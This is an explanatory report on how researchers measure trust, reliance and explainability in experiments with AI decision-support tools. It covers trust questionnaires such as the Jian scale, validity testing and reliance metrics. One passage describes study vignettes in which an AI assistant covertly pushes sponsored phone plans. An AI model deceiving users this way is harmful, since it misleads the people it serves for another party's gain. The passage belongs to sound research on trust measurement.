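# Measuring trust and explainability in experiments on AI decision-support interfaces

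## What these experiments try to measure

An AI decision-support tool is a program that recommends a course of action to a person, such as a doctor, loan officer or plant engineer, who makes the decision. Researchers test these tools on volunteers and often claim that people trusted the interface, or that its explanations built trust. To support such claims, they have to quantify trust, and they do so in very different ways. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, found studies that measured trust by users' confidence, by their reliance on the system and by a plain trust rating, and warned that these differences make results hard to compare.

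A hypothetical example helps distinguish these measures. A technician at a power plant looks after a cooling-water pump. Her screen shows the pump's vibration, bearing temperature and flow, alongside a tool's recommendation either to perform maintenance now or to delay it until the next planned shutdown. A line underneath names the reading that most influenced the recommendation, in this case vibration. She then decides whether to perform the maintenance now or delay it. Unnecessary maintenance takes the pump out of service for a day, while delaying necessary maintenance may wreck it.

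### The tool, the attitude and the act

Trustworthiness is a property of the tool. If its recommendations turn out right for 19 pumps in 20, that is true even if the technician has never opened the program. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020) add that a tool is trustworthy only for something specific, which they call a contract. A tool that predicts bearing wear well may be useless for leaking seals.

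Trust is an attitude held by the person using the interface. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) reports that research on AI most often uses the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that drew on studies of trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person.

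Both conditions matter. If the technician can see oil pouring from the bearing housing, she already knows the answer and doesn't need the tool. Lee and See hold that trust plays no part when a person does not depend on the other party for her goals. Vulnerability means that she stands to lose something if the tool is wrong. Jacovi and Miller also require that she see the bad outcome as undesirable and possible. A technician who thinks the tool cannot fail, or who does not care what happens to the pump, does not trust the tool in this sense.

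This is a problem for experiments, because a student judging a picture of a pump loses nothing by answering wrongly. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) classes a survey rating collected under those conditions as a measure of confidence, not trust. Jacovi and Miller go further, arguing that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task evaluates neither trust nor trustworthiness. They sorted the seven datasets of a benchmark for explainable language models, using text length as a rough gauge of effort, and found only two or three where the task was laborious and a mistake could do harm. Paying participants for right answers restores some risk, but Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, report that such payment is often the only stake in laboratory work on advice. It is unclear how well a small bonus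 substitutes for the risk of wrecking a pump.

The technician relies on the tool when her decision depends on its advice. Lee and See use a sequence from attitude research in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so either can occur without the other. The technician may trust a recommendation to perform maintenance but delay because no crew is free. She may also distrust the tool but follow it because the shift rules require it. Some researchers instead define trust as the intention, a willingness to accept vulnerability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses that wording but still separates trust from acting on advice. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions with a simple model in which a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against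 the perceived risk.

Students in the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, apparently because these were easy to reach and let them ask anonymously. This qualitative study can't establish how common the pattern is, but it shows that usage counts and trust ratings may rank the same sources in opposite orders.

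People can also trust a tool more or less than it deserves. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do; too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Jacovi and Miller add that trust is warranted only if the tool's trustworthiness caused it, so trust that comes from a polished screen is unwarranted even when the tool is good. They propose testing this by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If the technician works with a degraded version for a month and her trust does not change, it was not based on the quality of the recommendations.

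Explainability is the degree to which a tool's interface lets its intended users understand why the tool gave an output. The line about vibration is an explanation, but how much explainability it provides depends on who reads it. A vibration specialist may see at once why the tool recommends opening the pump, while a new hire learns only that some number was high.

### From a construct to a number

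Researchers cannot observe the technician's trust directly, so they must infer it from what they can observe. Social scientists call such a property a construct, and they call the rule that turns it into data an operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the difference with socioeconomic status. Income is an easy proxy for it, but an artist with a fortune and a low income would score too low.

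One way to measure the technician's trust is to ask her to rate the statement "I trust this tool" from 1 to 7. Another is to count how many of 20 recommendations she accepts. The rating measures trust only if she can report her own attitude and reads the statement as the researchers meant it. The count measures trust only if she accepts recommendations because she trusts the tool, but she might have made the same decisions without it.

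A measure is reliable if it gives the same reading when nothing has changed. If the technician answers 6 on Monday and 2 on Thursday without having used the tool in between, the rating has poor test-retest reliability. But if she had watched the tool miss a failing pump on Wednesday, the drop would reflect a change in her trust rather than a flaw in the measure. Jacobs and Wallach cite a real case of poor test-retest reliability, in which an evaluation model gave a New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Questionnaires with several items also need internal consistency, which means that answers to items meant to measure the same attitude should correlate.

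Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. Even a perfectly reliable measure can capture the wrong thing. Researchers gather several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

Convergent validity is a measure's agreement with other measures of the same construct. The technician's single rating should rise and fall with her score on an established trust questionnaire. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement is only useful if the other measure has been properly validated, since two flawed measures can agree because they share a flaw.

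Discriminant validity is the absence of correlations that should not be there. If the technician's trust rating followed her rating of the screen's looks almost perfectly, the researchers would have reason to suspect that they had measured how much she liked its appearance instead of how much she trusted it. They could not be sure, because an attractive screen can also produce real but unwarranted trust. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand how strongly the two ratings should be related.

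Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts something outside itself. A trust rating should help to forecast, for instance, whether the technician checks the pump with a handheld meter before she follows the next recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.425 between what participants said about their reliance on an AI system and how far they followed its recommendations. That accounts for about 18% of the variation, which is useful for describing a group but a poor basis for predicting what one technician will do.

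Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so no single test can permanently establish a measure's validity. Larasati and colleagues found that most studies of trust in AI that used adapted questionnaires included only one validation test or none.

### The judge and the advisor

The count of accepted recommendations could not isolate the tool's influence, because the technician might have made the same decisions without it. The standard solution in research on human advice is the judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor gives an opinion. Kämmer and colleagues, who reviewed 143 articles on advice, describe the usual laboratory procedure. Participants give their own answer, see someone else's, and then give a revised answer, which the researchers often compare with a benchmark. In studies of decision support, the advisor is an AI model.

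In a pump trial, the technician first sees the readings alone and records an initial decision, such as delaying maintenance. The tool then recommends maintenance, and she makes a final decision, either sticking with the delay or switching. The researchers compare her final decision with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. They know it because the case comes from a pump whose bearing somebody later opened and inspected.

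If she switches, the advice very likely changed her mind. If the bearing was worn, the tool corrected her mistake, but if it was sound, she gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Her behaviour on screen is the same in both cases. Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person uses correct advice and rejects wrong advice because she can tell them apart. To assess this, they need all four records: the initial decision, the advice, the final decision and the ground truth.

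The procedure reveals little when the participant and the tool agree from the start. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) therefore showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's initial choice. In a pre-study with ten students, nobody had changed a decision after the tool agreed. The shortcut saves time, but participants learned the rule, so they could infer that the model agreed when no advice appeared. Agreement may also make a person surer of a wrong answer, and a yes-or-no decision doesn't record this. The study asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with each initial decision. Asking again after the advice would detect such a change.

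Researchers call this order of events a sequential protocol. In a concurrent protocol, the advice is there from the beginning, as it is on the technician's everyday screen, so researchers can't tell what she would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, so the results may not apply to a technician with ten years on the job.

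Ground truth is much harder to get outside the laboratory. If the technician performs the maintenance, she finds out how worn the bearing was, but never how long the pump would have kept running.

### From explanation to better decisions

Many studies of explanations assume a chain of effects in which an explanation helps users understand the tool, understanding leads them to trust it, trust leads them to rely on it, and their decisions improve. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built much the same idea into the explainable-AI programme it launched in 2016. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) quotes the programme's aim of letting users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) hypothesises that good explanations give users a good mental model, or internal picture of how the system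 works, which then produces appropriate trust and good performance. The order varies even within the programme. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), better performance comes before appropriate trust and helps produce it.

The idea that explanations increase trust is called the explainability-trust hypothesis, a term that the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) takes from Kästner and colleagues. The survey describes the experimental results as mixed and suggests this may be because a good explanation can also expose a bad recommendation. If an explanation showed a technician that the colour of the pump housing was the decisive factor in a recommendation, she ought to trust the tool less, but an experiment that counts only increases in trust would record the explanation as a failure. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) likewise states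 that explanations should raise trust only where the trust is justified.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the assumption that explanation must come before trust. It suggests that people may need trust because explanation is difficult. Lee and See had already argued that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely. They also noted that trust can come from a tool's track record and its designers' intended purpose, as well as from knowing how it works. A technician who has seen the tool be right about 200 pumps may trust it without having read any explanations.

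So a result for one link says little about the next, and each needs its own measure:

| Link | What researchers could record for the technician |
|---|---|
| Explanation to understanding | Whether she can predict the tool's recommendation for new readings, with and without the explanation |
| Understanding to trust | Her score on a validated trust questionnaire, alongside the prediction score |
| Trust to reliance | How often she changes her initial decision after contrary advice, alongside the trust score |
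| Reliance to better decisions | How often her final decision is correct, separately for correct and wrong advice |

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding (estimated effect 0.351) and perceived trust (0.255). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, was consistent with the idea that perceived understanding accounted for part of the gain in trust. But both measures were participants' own impressions, and people can feel that they understand a tool and still fail to predict what it will do. The paper also cautions that the study measured perceived understanding without varying it independently, so the analysis cannot establish the causal order.

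*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used reliance rather than self-reports to measure what it calls demonstrated trust. It tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what input values would have changed the recommendation. Explanations that gave a range of such values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value had no statistically significant effect. The advantage of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key information from participants, because then every group relied on the AI in most cases. In Lee and See's terms, this is a finding about reliance rather than trust, since people who lack information may rely on a tool even if they don't trust it.

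The last link can fail even when the headline score improves. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect. If a tool is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it slightly more often will raise such a score, even an explanation that nobody understood.

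## Trust questionnaires and what they measure

Researchers who treat trust as an attitude usually measure it by asking people. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire is the Jian scale, a list of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Some papers abbreviate it as TPA and others as TIAS, so two studies can seem to have used different questionnaires when they used the same one.

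Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements, or items, express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". The technician with the cooling-water pump might fill in the questionnaire after using the maintenance tool for a week, and the researchers would average her answers.

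### Building the Jian scale

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, gives an early account of the scale. *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*, a conference paper from the same project, explains that the researchers developed the scale because earlier questionnaires had no empirical basis and did not separate trust from distrust.

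*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jian and colleagues developed the scale's 12 items from single words. Participants rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust, first in general, then between people, and then between people and automated systems. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. They then used a cluster analysis, which groups words with similar ratings, to arrive at the items.

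Their scoring rule follows from that conclusion. Researchers subtract each distrust answer from 8, so a 7 for "deceptive" becomes a 1, and combine all 12 answers into one trust score.

But the correlations describe what words mean, and opposite words can both apply to the same tool. The technician may well agree that "dependable" is the opposite of "deceptive" and still find the tool dependable about bearings and deceptive about seals.

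The finished scale also received little testing at first. In the HRI Scale Database, a collection of expert reviews of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, reviewers credit the original paper with 6 of 13 good-practice criteria. They note that the researchers tested words, while the final scale consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. The paper also did not define trust or give evidence of the scale's reliability or validity, which other people provided, mostly much later.

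### Do the twelve items measure one thing?

Researchers usually use factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between answers, to check whether a questionnaire measures one thing or several. Wright and colleagues collected 503 completed Jian questionnaires from six US Army experiments in which people worked with an autonomous agent. Answers to "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, and answers to "deceptive" and "underhanded" at 0.76. Answers to "deceptive" (reverse-scored) and "confident" correlated at only 0.36. The items appear to form two groups, with stronger correlations within each group than between them.

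Factor analysis models such a pattern with a few unobserved variables, called factors. An item's loading describes how closely its answers follow a factor, and a standardised loading near 1 means they follow it very closely. If a single factor underlies all the answers, the correlation between any two items should equal the product of their standardised loadings. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the data to estimate how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify the factors beforehand and check how closely the predicted correlations match the observed ones.

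Spain and colleagues ran the first such check in 2008. Sixty students monitored a task with an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three trials. A model with two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted their answers best. Wright and colleagues also found two factors, both in the 503 questionnaires and in a smaller set of one questionnaire from each of 91 people. The smaller set matters because repeated answers from one person are not independent.

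Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test, this time with AI. They recruited US residents online and kept 1,485 after removing careless respondents. Each person watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, and saw one system behave well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the Jian scale after each video, with "AI" in place of "system".

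The researchers then compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model using three fit indices. RMSEA and SRMR measure misfit, so lower is better. CFI measures improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated, so higher is better.

| Index | Cutoff the researchers set | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or below | 0.085 | 0.051 |
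| CFI | 0.95 or above | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model misses all three cutoffs. Its loadings for "deceptive" and "underhanded" are 0.59 and 0.48, which predict a correlation of only about 0.28 between two nearly synonymous statements. The two-factor model's loadings are 0.74 and 0.68, which predict a correlation of about 0.50. The two-factor model is clearly better, but it still misses the RMSEA cutoff by a wide margin.

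The item "I am familiar with the system" fits poorly whichever factor it is assigned to. It loads at 0.49 on the trust factor, while the other six trust items load at 0.74 or more. Wright and colleagues also found it weak and suggested that researchers consider dropping it. This makes sense, since a technician can be familiar with a tool she doesn't trust because she has spent years correcting its mistakes.

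The trust and distrust scores both changed with what people saw. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and the corresponding averages for the cars were 4.10 and 2.06. Distrust moved the other way by similar amounts. But the good and bad versions differed blatantly, so the study doesn't show whether the scale would detect the effect of one extra line of explanation on a screen.

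Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately, without reverse-scoring any items, and never combining the two scores. They also urge researchers to check how the scale performs in their own data before interpreting the results.

The study's main limitation is that participants only observed the AI. They didn't use it, depend on it or stand to lose anything if it failed, so it is doubtful how much trust, as Lee and See define it, there was to measure. All participants lived in the US, and the study covered only cars and chatbots. It is unknown whether the same two factors would appear among plant engineers who have to act on a tool's advice.

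### What a single score leaves out

Suppose two technicians, A and B, answer the Jian scale on sliders that allow fractional ratings from 1 to 7. A rates every trust item 6 and every distrust item 5, while B rates them 4.75 and 3.25.

| | Seven trust items | Five distrust items | Distrust after reversing | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | (7 × 6 + 5 × 3) / 12 = 4.75 |
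| B | 4.75 | 3.25 | 8 − 3.25 = 4.75 | (7 × 4.75 + 5 × 4.75) / 12 = 4.75 |

A and B both score 4.75 out of 7. B is mildly positive about the tool and has few worries. A is both strongly confident in it and strongly suspicious of it, perhaps because she has seen it catch several worn bearings and miss several leaking seals. A manager who wants A to use the tool well should probably find out about the seals, but he can't tell from the single score that he needs to ask.

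The single score also doesn't distinguish distrust from ignorance. A new hire who has never opened the tool might answer 2 to every item because she has no reason to trust or distrust it. Her score would be (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12 = 3.67, close to the middle of the scale. To separate these cases, Scharowski and colleagues adapt a grid of trust and distrust from research on trust between people. Low scores on both suggest a lack of knowledge, high scores on both suggest mixed experience, and a high score on only one means trust or distrust alone.

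A's answers could also come from a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, or from careless reading. Either habit can produce high scores for both trust and distrust without any real ambivalence. Reversing half the items is a traditional remedy, because a habit of agreeing then raises the scores on some items and lowers them on others.

Researchers cannot easily tell ambivalence from carelessness in questionnaire answers. Wright and colleagues discarded questionnaires as contradictory when at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers. This rule would have excluded a conscientious technician who answered 5 to most items because she had mixed feelings. If anything, excluding such responses should make trust and distrust look more like opposites, yet two factors still emerged.

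Every distrust item in the Jian scale is negative and every trust item is positive, so the two factors may partly reflect how people respond to negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened with questionnaires about usability and website design, but argue that theory supports a distinction between trust and distrust, whereas it did not support separate factors in those cases.

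Some evidence beyond the factor analysis also suggests that trust and distrust are separate. Positive emotion correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two correlations should have been about the same size. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70 overall, but much of this comes from pooling answers about good and bad AI. A rough calculation from the published group means and standard deviations puts the correlation among people who watched the same video at about −0.46, much weaker than the −0.95 between words.

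None of this rules out a wording effect, since a habit of agreeing would also weaken the correlation. A better test would include negative statements about trust, such as "I have no confidence in the system". If these grouped with the distrust items, wording would be the likely cause. Until this is settled, reporting two scores is safer, because readers can compute the single score from them but not the reverse.

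### Three items instead of twelve

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) also tested the scale, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, and judged it more favourably. They ran two studies, each with 270 people who read short stories about AI systems. The first study varied the AI's performance. In one story, an assistant had helped the reader choose a phone plan, which either suited them well or left them with poor reception and too little data for six months. The second study varied integrity, for example by having the assistant push sponsored plans without saying they were sponsored.

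Jian scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better system in every comparison. They also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendation, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, gender, a general tendency to trust people or machines, and which version of the story people had read. Together, Jian scores and these factors explained at least 70% of the variation in people's stated intentions. This is good evidence that the scale measures something relevant to trust, although people may not act as they said they would.

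McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they averaged all 12 items into one score because the scale had high internal consistency. Its coefficient alpha, a standard measure of that consistency, was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, which they took as a sign that the items measure a similar construct.

This argument is weak, because alpha can be high when a questionnaire measures two things. For standardised answers, alpha depends only on the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

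α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A high alpha is weak evidence that one score is enough. Suppose seven trust items correlate at 0.8 with each other, five distrust items correlate at 0.6 with each other, and each trust item correlates at 0.4 with each distrust item. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is about 0.56, and alpha is 0.94. If the trust items had no correlation with the distrust items, alpha would still be 0.86.

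McGrath and colleagues also wanted a shorter scale. Answering twelve questions interrupts people's work, so researchers tend to use the Jian scale only at the end of a task or block. The shorter version, called the S-TIAS, keeps the three items that performed best in their data. These state that the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, that the assistant is reliable, and that the respondent can trust it.

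The short form did at least as well as the full scale in two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, that gave each person only one version. Its scores differed by 2.1 standard deviations between good and bad performance, compared with 1.6 for the full scale, and by 1.9 between good and bad integrity, compared with 1.8. Models with the short form explained 85% and 88% of the variation in people's intentions, compared with 80% and 76% for the full scale.

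That is impressive for three questions, but part of the result comes from how the items were chosen. One criterion was how closely they correlated with people's intentions to follow the system, so it isn't surprising that they predict those intentions. Using new participants guards against chance correlations in the first samples, but the short form may still measure willingness to use the tool rather than trust.

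The S-TIAS also has no distrust items, so it can't identify an ambivalent technician like A. It has no item about integrity either, though *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* points out that the scale still registered the assistant's dishonesty. This suggests that people who catch a tool favouring sponsors lose confidence in it generally. But a low score would not show whether they thought the tool was incompetent or dishonest, and a designer would need to respond very differently to those complaints.

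Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable either. After reading about the badly performing assistant, people averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short one. The full-scale score was probably higher because the assistant was useless but not deceptive or underhanded, so the reverse-scored distrust items raised the average. A study that switched from the full scale to the short one halfway through could therefore report a loss of trust that had not occurred.

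### Other scales, other kinds of trust

Researchers have developed alternatives to the Jian scale, either for explainable AI or from a theory of trust. One is the Trust Scale for Explainable AI (TXAI), which Hoffman and colleagues recommended without having tested it empirically. A 2023 study that shares some authors with *To Trust or Distrust AI* tested both scales with an AI that estimated property values. The TXAI performed well after one item was removed. The Jian scale reached acceptable quality only after two items were removed and trust and distrust were treated as separate factors. The TXAI did better in this test, but the evidence covers a single low-risk task. The AI also behaved well throughout, so the study doesn't show how either scale works when a tool deserves distrust.

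Chancey and colleagues published a scale in 2017 that follows Lee and See's three bases of trust: the automation's performance, process (how it works) and purpose. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared this scale with the Jian scale using data from earlier experiments. Because the same people answered more than once, they used a multilevel analysis, which separates stable differences between people from changes within each person. They found trust and distrust factors in the Jian scale and performance, process and purpose factors in the Chancey scale. The two scales were only weakly related.

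This is a serious failure of convergent validity if researchers treat the two scales as measures of the same thing. It could also explain some conflicting results about explanations. A line on the screen saying that vibration drove the recommendation gives the technician information about the tool's process. It might raise her process score on the Chancey scale without reducing her wariness of the tool, which the Jian scale would record. With the same technician and screen, an experiment using the Chancey scale would then find that explanations build trust, and one using the Jian scale would find that they don't.

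Körber's 2019 scale also starts from theory. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, it defines trust as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, in the expectation that the system will do something that matters to the user. Its 19 items cover the system's competence, how predictable and understandable it is, the user's familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, and attitudes to automation in general. Only a few, such as "I trust the system", address trust directly.

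Körber's scale is listed in the database as meeting 8 of 13 criteria, two more than the Jian scale. Körber started from a theory, which made the scale's aim clearer. He defined the construct and reported tests of reliability and validity. But he added two items after the analysis, and the reviewers found no follow-up test of the factor structure. They also judged that the final items do not capture trust as he had defined it.

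The breadth of the Körber scale is useful as long as researchers score its parts separately. One item reads "I was able to understand why things happened". If a team includes this item in a total trust score and then tests whether explanations increase trust, an explanation that people find clear will raise the total even if they trust the system no more than before. Reporting understanding and trust as separate scores avoids this problem and lets the team examine whether one leads to the other.

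Scharowski and colleagues make the related complaint that some trust questionnaires measure how capable or benevolent a system seems rather than trust itself. Such beliefs can be a basis for trust, but a technician may believe the tool is competent and still not want to risk a pump by relying on it.

### Home-made questions and one-off ratings

Many researchers use none of these scales. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, examined 128 highly cited articles that measured trust in AI, chosen from 1,156 across many disciplines. They found the following:

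| Practice | Articles out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Measured trust only once | 88 |
| Used a standardised questionnaire | 74 |
| Developed their own items | 35 |
| Used the Jian scale | 17 |

Even the 74 articles with standardised questionnaires are hard to compare because, apart from the Jian scale, they drew on 51 sources, most of which appeared in only one or two articles.

The most cited article introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions, and measured trust with questions such as whether participants would trust a given prediction. Benk and colleagues note that the article never defined trust. The second most cited article, a study of automated vehicles, adapted trust items from work on online shopping. Shopping online and riding in an automated vehicle both involve uncertainty, but it's far from obvious that the same items measure trust in both.

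*Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) notes that no trust scale is universally accepted and assembles a new one from earlier scales. Its items include whether "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being" and whether it keeps its promises. A respondent who thinks software cannot care about anyone must give the first item the lowest score, however much she trusts the software to forecast bearing wear.

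A single rating, such as "I trust this tool" from 1 to 7, is the shortest home-made measure. How much more random error it contains than an average of several answers depends on how different the other questions are. The three items of the S-TIAS had an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them. Respondents were almost answering the same question three times, so asking once would have been nearly as precise. The more serious problems are that each team words its single question differently and that one question can't separate trust from distrust. McGrath and colleagues plan to report on a single-item measure of their own, which would at least give researchers a common wording.

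Measuring trust only once, as 88 of the 128 articles did, has a different drawback. If the technician scores 5 at the end of an experiment, she may have arrived with a high opinion of AI and kept it, risen from 2, or fallen from 7 after the tool missed a failing pump. Researchers who want to know how trust grows, breaks down and recovers have to measure it repeatedly.

Asking for ratings after each of 20 recommendations would have taken 240 answers with the full Jian scale and 60 with the S-TIAS. In one of the Army experiments that Wright and colleagues analysed, the full scale was scheduled 22 times, and they had to discard 95 of the 308 questionnaires. Tedium was not the only cause, because some of those came from confederates who worked for the researchers and filled in for missing participants. Repeated questions may also change the trust they are meant to measure. A technician who has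 to say every ten minutes whether she is suspicious of the tool's intent may start to suspect it.

A sensible compromise would be to use the full scale before and after the experiment and ask a few short items in between, after events expected to affect trust, such as the tool's first visible mistake. The short items must keep the same wording, and the analysis has to account for repeated answers from the same person.

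### When scores from two groups are not comparable

Suppose experienced engineers average 5.3 on the trust items and new hires average 4.4. Concluding that the engineers trust the tool more requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

A simple model of an answer makes the condition precise:

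answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

An item's intercept is its starting level, and its loading is how strongly the answer changes with trust. Suppose the engineers and the new hires trust the tool equally and answer 5 to six of the seven trust items, but on "I am familiar with the system" the engineers answer 7 and the new hires 1. The engineers average (6 × 5 + 7) / 7 = 5.29 and the new hires (6 × 5 + 1) / 7 = 4.43. The whole gap comes from the groups' different intercepts on the familiarity item, not from a difference in trust.

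Researchers test for invariance in steps, each stricter than the last. They first check whether the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. If the engineers' answers form separate trust and distrust factors and the new hires' answers form just one, the groups have no common score to compare. Next they check whether the loadings are equal. If so, they can compare how trust relates to other things, such as experience, in the two groups. Finally, they check the intercepts, and they can compare the groups' averages only if these are equal too. If one or two items fail, researchers can let those items differ between the groups and base the comparison on the rest.

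The item "I am wary of the system" may not measure trust the same way in nuclear plant operators as in students. An operator may regard wariness towards every instrument as part of the job and answer 6 about a tool she trusts, while a student who answers 6 probably means that something seems off. Even with ordinary respondents the item was ambiguous, since it loaded on both factors in the first study by McGrath and colleagues.

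The same issue arises when the same people rate two interfaces. One Jian item concerns suspicion of the system's "intent, action, or output". On a screen without explanations, the output is the recommendation, but if designers add an explanation, the output includes that text too. A clumsy sentence in the explanation may then raise the distrust score of a technician whose opinion of the recommendations hasn't changed. Having everyone use both interfaces removes differences in how individuals use the scale, but an item's meaning can still change between screens.

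Changes in wording and language add to the difficulty. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the original items, often by replacing "system" with another term, although the choice of term affects how people judge a technology. Benk and colleagues note that separate trust and distrust scores are recommended for the German translation of the Jian scale, while the English original combines them, so studies using the two versions could report different scores from identical answers.

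There is little evidence of invariance. Scharowski and colleagues pooled their four groups of answers after finding no substantial differences in how individual items performed, but the paper's main text reports no formal invariance test. The differences between good and bad AI are therefore convincing mainly because they are so large. A gap of 0.3 points between two versions of an interface would be much less convincing.

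A formal test also needs more people than most studies of specialists can recruit. Scharowski and colleagues followed a rule of thumb of about 20 observations for each quantity to be estimated. The two-factor model of the Jian scale has 25 such quantities, so each group would need 500 respondents, and few nuclear plants could supply that many operators. Researchers running a small study can still publish results for each item, so that readers can see whether one odd statement produced the difference. They can also ask a few operators to explain aloud how they understand each statement before collecting any scores.

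## Recording reliance and deciding when it shows trust

Researchers can record what the technician does with the tool's advice instead of asking her about the tool. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that such records are a poor measure of trust, because trust is an attitude and rating scales capture attitudes better. Larasati and colleagues likewise recommend measuring trust and behaviour separately. But behaviour is the right thing to record if the question is whether people rely on the tool, and researchers can measure it numerically in several ways.

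### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose the technician judges 20 pumps on her own and then sees the tool's recommendation for each. Her decisions matched the tool's on 12 pumps and differed on the other 8. She now changes her mind about 6 of those 8.

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, here 18 of 20, or 90%. It is easy to calculate because it doesn't require recording initial decisions, but it counts the 12 pumps on which the tool changed nothing. A technician who agreed with the tool on 18 pumps from the start and ignored it on the other two would also score 90%.

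The switch fraction is the share of decisions that the technician changed to match the advice. Raees and Papangelis describe it as a percentage of decisions in their main text but divide by the number of initial disagreements in their appendix. For this technician, the first method gives 30% (6 of 20) and the second gives 75% (6 of 8). Dividing by disagreements makes more sense, because she can only switch to the tool's answer if she started with a different one. Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was correct, unlike relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which depend on whether she or the tool was right.

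When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the technician first estimates that a bearing will last 40 days, the tool's estimate is 20, and she settles on 25. She has moved 15 of the 20 days towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she kept her estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the tool's. Other answers give stranger results:

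| Initial estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 25 | 0.75 | She moved most of the way to the advice |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 1.25 | She went past the advice |
| 40 | 20 | 44 | −0.2 | She moved away from the advice |
| 21 | 20 | 18 | 3 | She made a small change after a tiny disagreement |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | undefined | She and the tool agreed from the start |

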